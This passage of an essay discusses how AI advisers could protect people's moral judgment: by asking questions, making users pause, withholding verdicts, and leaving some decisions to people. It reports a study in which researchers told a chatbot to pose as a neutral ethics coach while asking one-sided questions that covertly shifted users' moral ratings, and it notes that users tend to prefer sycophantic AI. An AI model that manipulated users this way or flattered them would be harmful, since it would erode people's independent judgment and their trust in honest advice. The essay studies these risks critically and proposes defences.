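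The evidence for such advisers is encouraging but indirect. In Mahjabin and Baten's experiment, an AI's questions made people rate themselves as humbler. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, asking for hints seemed to do less harm than asking for answers. Neither experiment tested moral decisions.

Questions can also manipulate people. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a chatbot that researchers instructed to act as a neutral, empathetic ethics coach while subtly changing users' moral judgments of an event. Users first rated how immoral the event was from 1 to 9. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot tried to raise it by asking about issues such as foreseeable harm and neglected alternatives. If it was above 5, the chatbot tried to lower it by asking about the motives of the person involved, the pressure of the situation and whether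 the consequences were reversible. The chatbot was told not to judge users or ask them to change their ratings.

A fair adviser might ask any of these questions, but the chatbot was manipulative because it asked only those that pushed one way. A user would find this hard to notice because the chatbot never stated a view for her to reject. She might also be more confident in her new opinion because she seemed to have reached it herself. She could protect herself by asking what questions someone on the other side would raise. Designers could have testers check whether an adviser asks equally hard questions of people who start with opposite views.

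Withholding an answer can also be morally wrong. Enoch's argument suggests that if the adviser detects that a plan would seriously harm someone, it should say so and not wait for the user to work it out. A Socratic adviser therefore needs exceptions for emergencies and serious harm, and its designers would have to decide what counts as serious.

### Making people pause

An interface could make people wait, or do something such as give a reason, before they accept an AI's recommendation. A pause gives people time to think, but they may not use it that way. Most of Hüholt's participants opened the AI's explanation during an enforced wait, but that does not show that the wait improved their judgment.

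The interface in *Bias in the Loop* made people type more when they disagreed with the AI, which discouraged them from correcting it. A hospital that wants its doctors to check AI recommendations should probably do the reverse and ask for a short reason when they accept one, at least in difficult cases.

Some small obstacles seem to make hardly any difference. Marcoccia and colleagues found this in experiments where people had to request the AI's answer. A specific warning may work better. In Kupfer and colleagues' small hiring study, it helped to tell people that such systems make errors.

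Pauses also take time from other work. A doctor who got 60 alerts a day would lose half an hour if each one made her wait 30 seconds, and most of those waits might do nothing for her patients. She might also learn to click through the form without reading it. It would be better to save the pauses for decisions that are hard to reverse and those where the AI is least reliable, as long as the software can identify them.

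### Withholding the verdict

A chatbot could also set out the considerations on each side without making a recommendation. The user would then have nothing to defer to, at least on the final decision. Giving a recommendation without reasons does not seem to help, because *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* found that such advice also changes people's judgments. All participants in that experiment received a recommendation, so it does not show what happens when people get only the reasons.

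An AI can still influence a decision without recommending anything, through which considerations it mentions and in what order. If it left out the father's dog, the daughter might not think of the dog. The analysts' final recommendations depended heavily on earlier choices that the agent had influenced, such as how to measure productivity. So the person should list what matters to her before she reads the AI's list, for the same reason that she should make her own judgment before she sees its recommendation.

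When the AI withholds its verdict, the user also loses some of the benefit of a good adviser. If she is right 80% of the time and the AI 95%, she could make up to 15 more mistakes in every 100 decisions than if she had followed its verdict, though fewer if its list of considerations helps her. Those mistakes matter little when a student is working through invented cases. When a nurse is deciding about a real patient, the software could show its verdict after she records her own, so that she still practices her judgment and is warned if the AI disagrees.

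Users may not want any of this. People tend to approve of conversations in which they hand over their judgment, and many participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment preferred a sycophantic AI. Park and colleagues' participants seemed to welcome disagreement when choosing whom to ask for advice. But when they considered using the same advisers for new tasks, their preferences shifted by about 13 percentage points toward the adviser that shared both their values and conclusions.

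A company that made its chatbot withhold answers could therefore lose users to one that did not. Schools, hospitals and employers can more freely choose such designs, because they decide which software their students and staff use and have reasons to want them to learn. An adult at home would have to turn the feature on herself, and the people most inclined to defer may be the least likely to do that.

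### Which decisions to keep

A simpler approach is to use AI for facts and leave moral questions to people. Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* argues for this using Adam Smith's idea that people learn to judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. Smith thought people had to do this imagining themselves. The essay argues that someone who asks ChatGPT whether she behaved well gets a judgment without practicing seeing herself as others would.

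The essay is by a parent of two small children who gladly uses AI to explain why the ocean is salty. But when a child asks why he can't take a toy from a friend who has two, the parent would rather struggle through an answer, because the parent knows the child and what happened that day, and both learn from the attempt.

This rule is sensible for parents but too strict to apply to everyone. A parent who is stuck could heed a chatbot's advice by asking how other people explain fairness to a four-year-old and then putting the answer in her own words, as parents have long done with books and grandparents. The rule also assumes that people can separate the facts from the moral question. But the daughter had to know what mattered before she knew which facts to ask for, and learning that a trial stay was possible changed how she saw the whole decision.

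In February 2026 the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, announced a Council on AI Ethics with nineteen members, modeled on an earlier presidential council on bioethics. The council's founding essay, *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), in The New Atlantis, recommends that people better understand who they are and who they hope to become before they ask what to do about AI. The council does not expect a pluralistic society to settle on one answer.

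The council's question helps people decide what to practice. Someone who wants to be good at handling money may reasonably let an app choose her presents, and someone else may reasonably do the reverse. But the question can't settle whether to defer on decisions that mainly affect other people. A judge may hope to become wiser by sentencing people herself, but the defendant's claim to a fair sentence is stronger than her claim to the practice.
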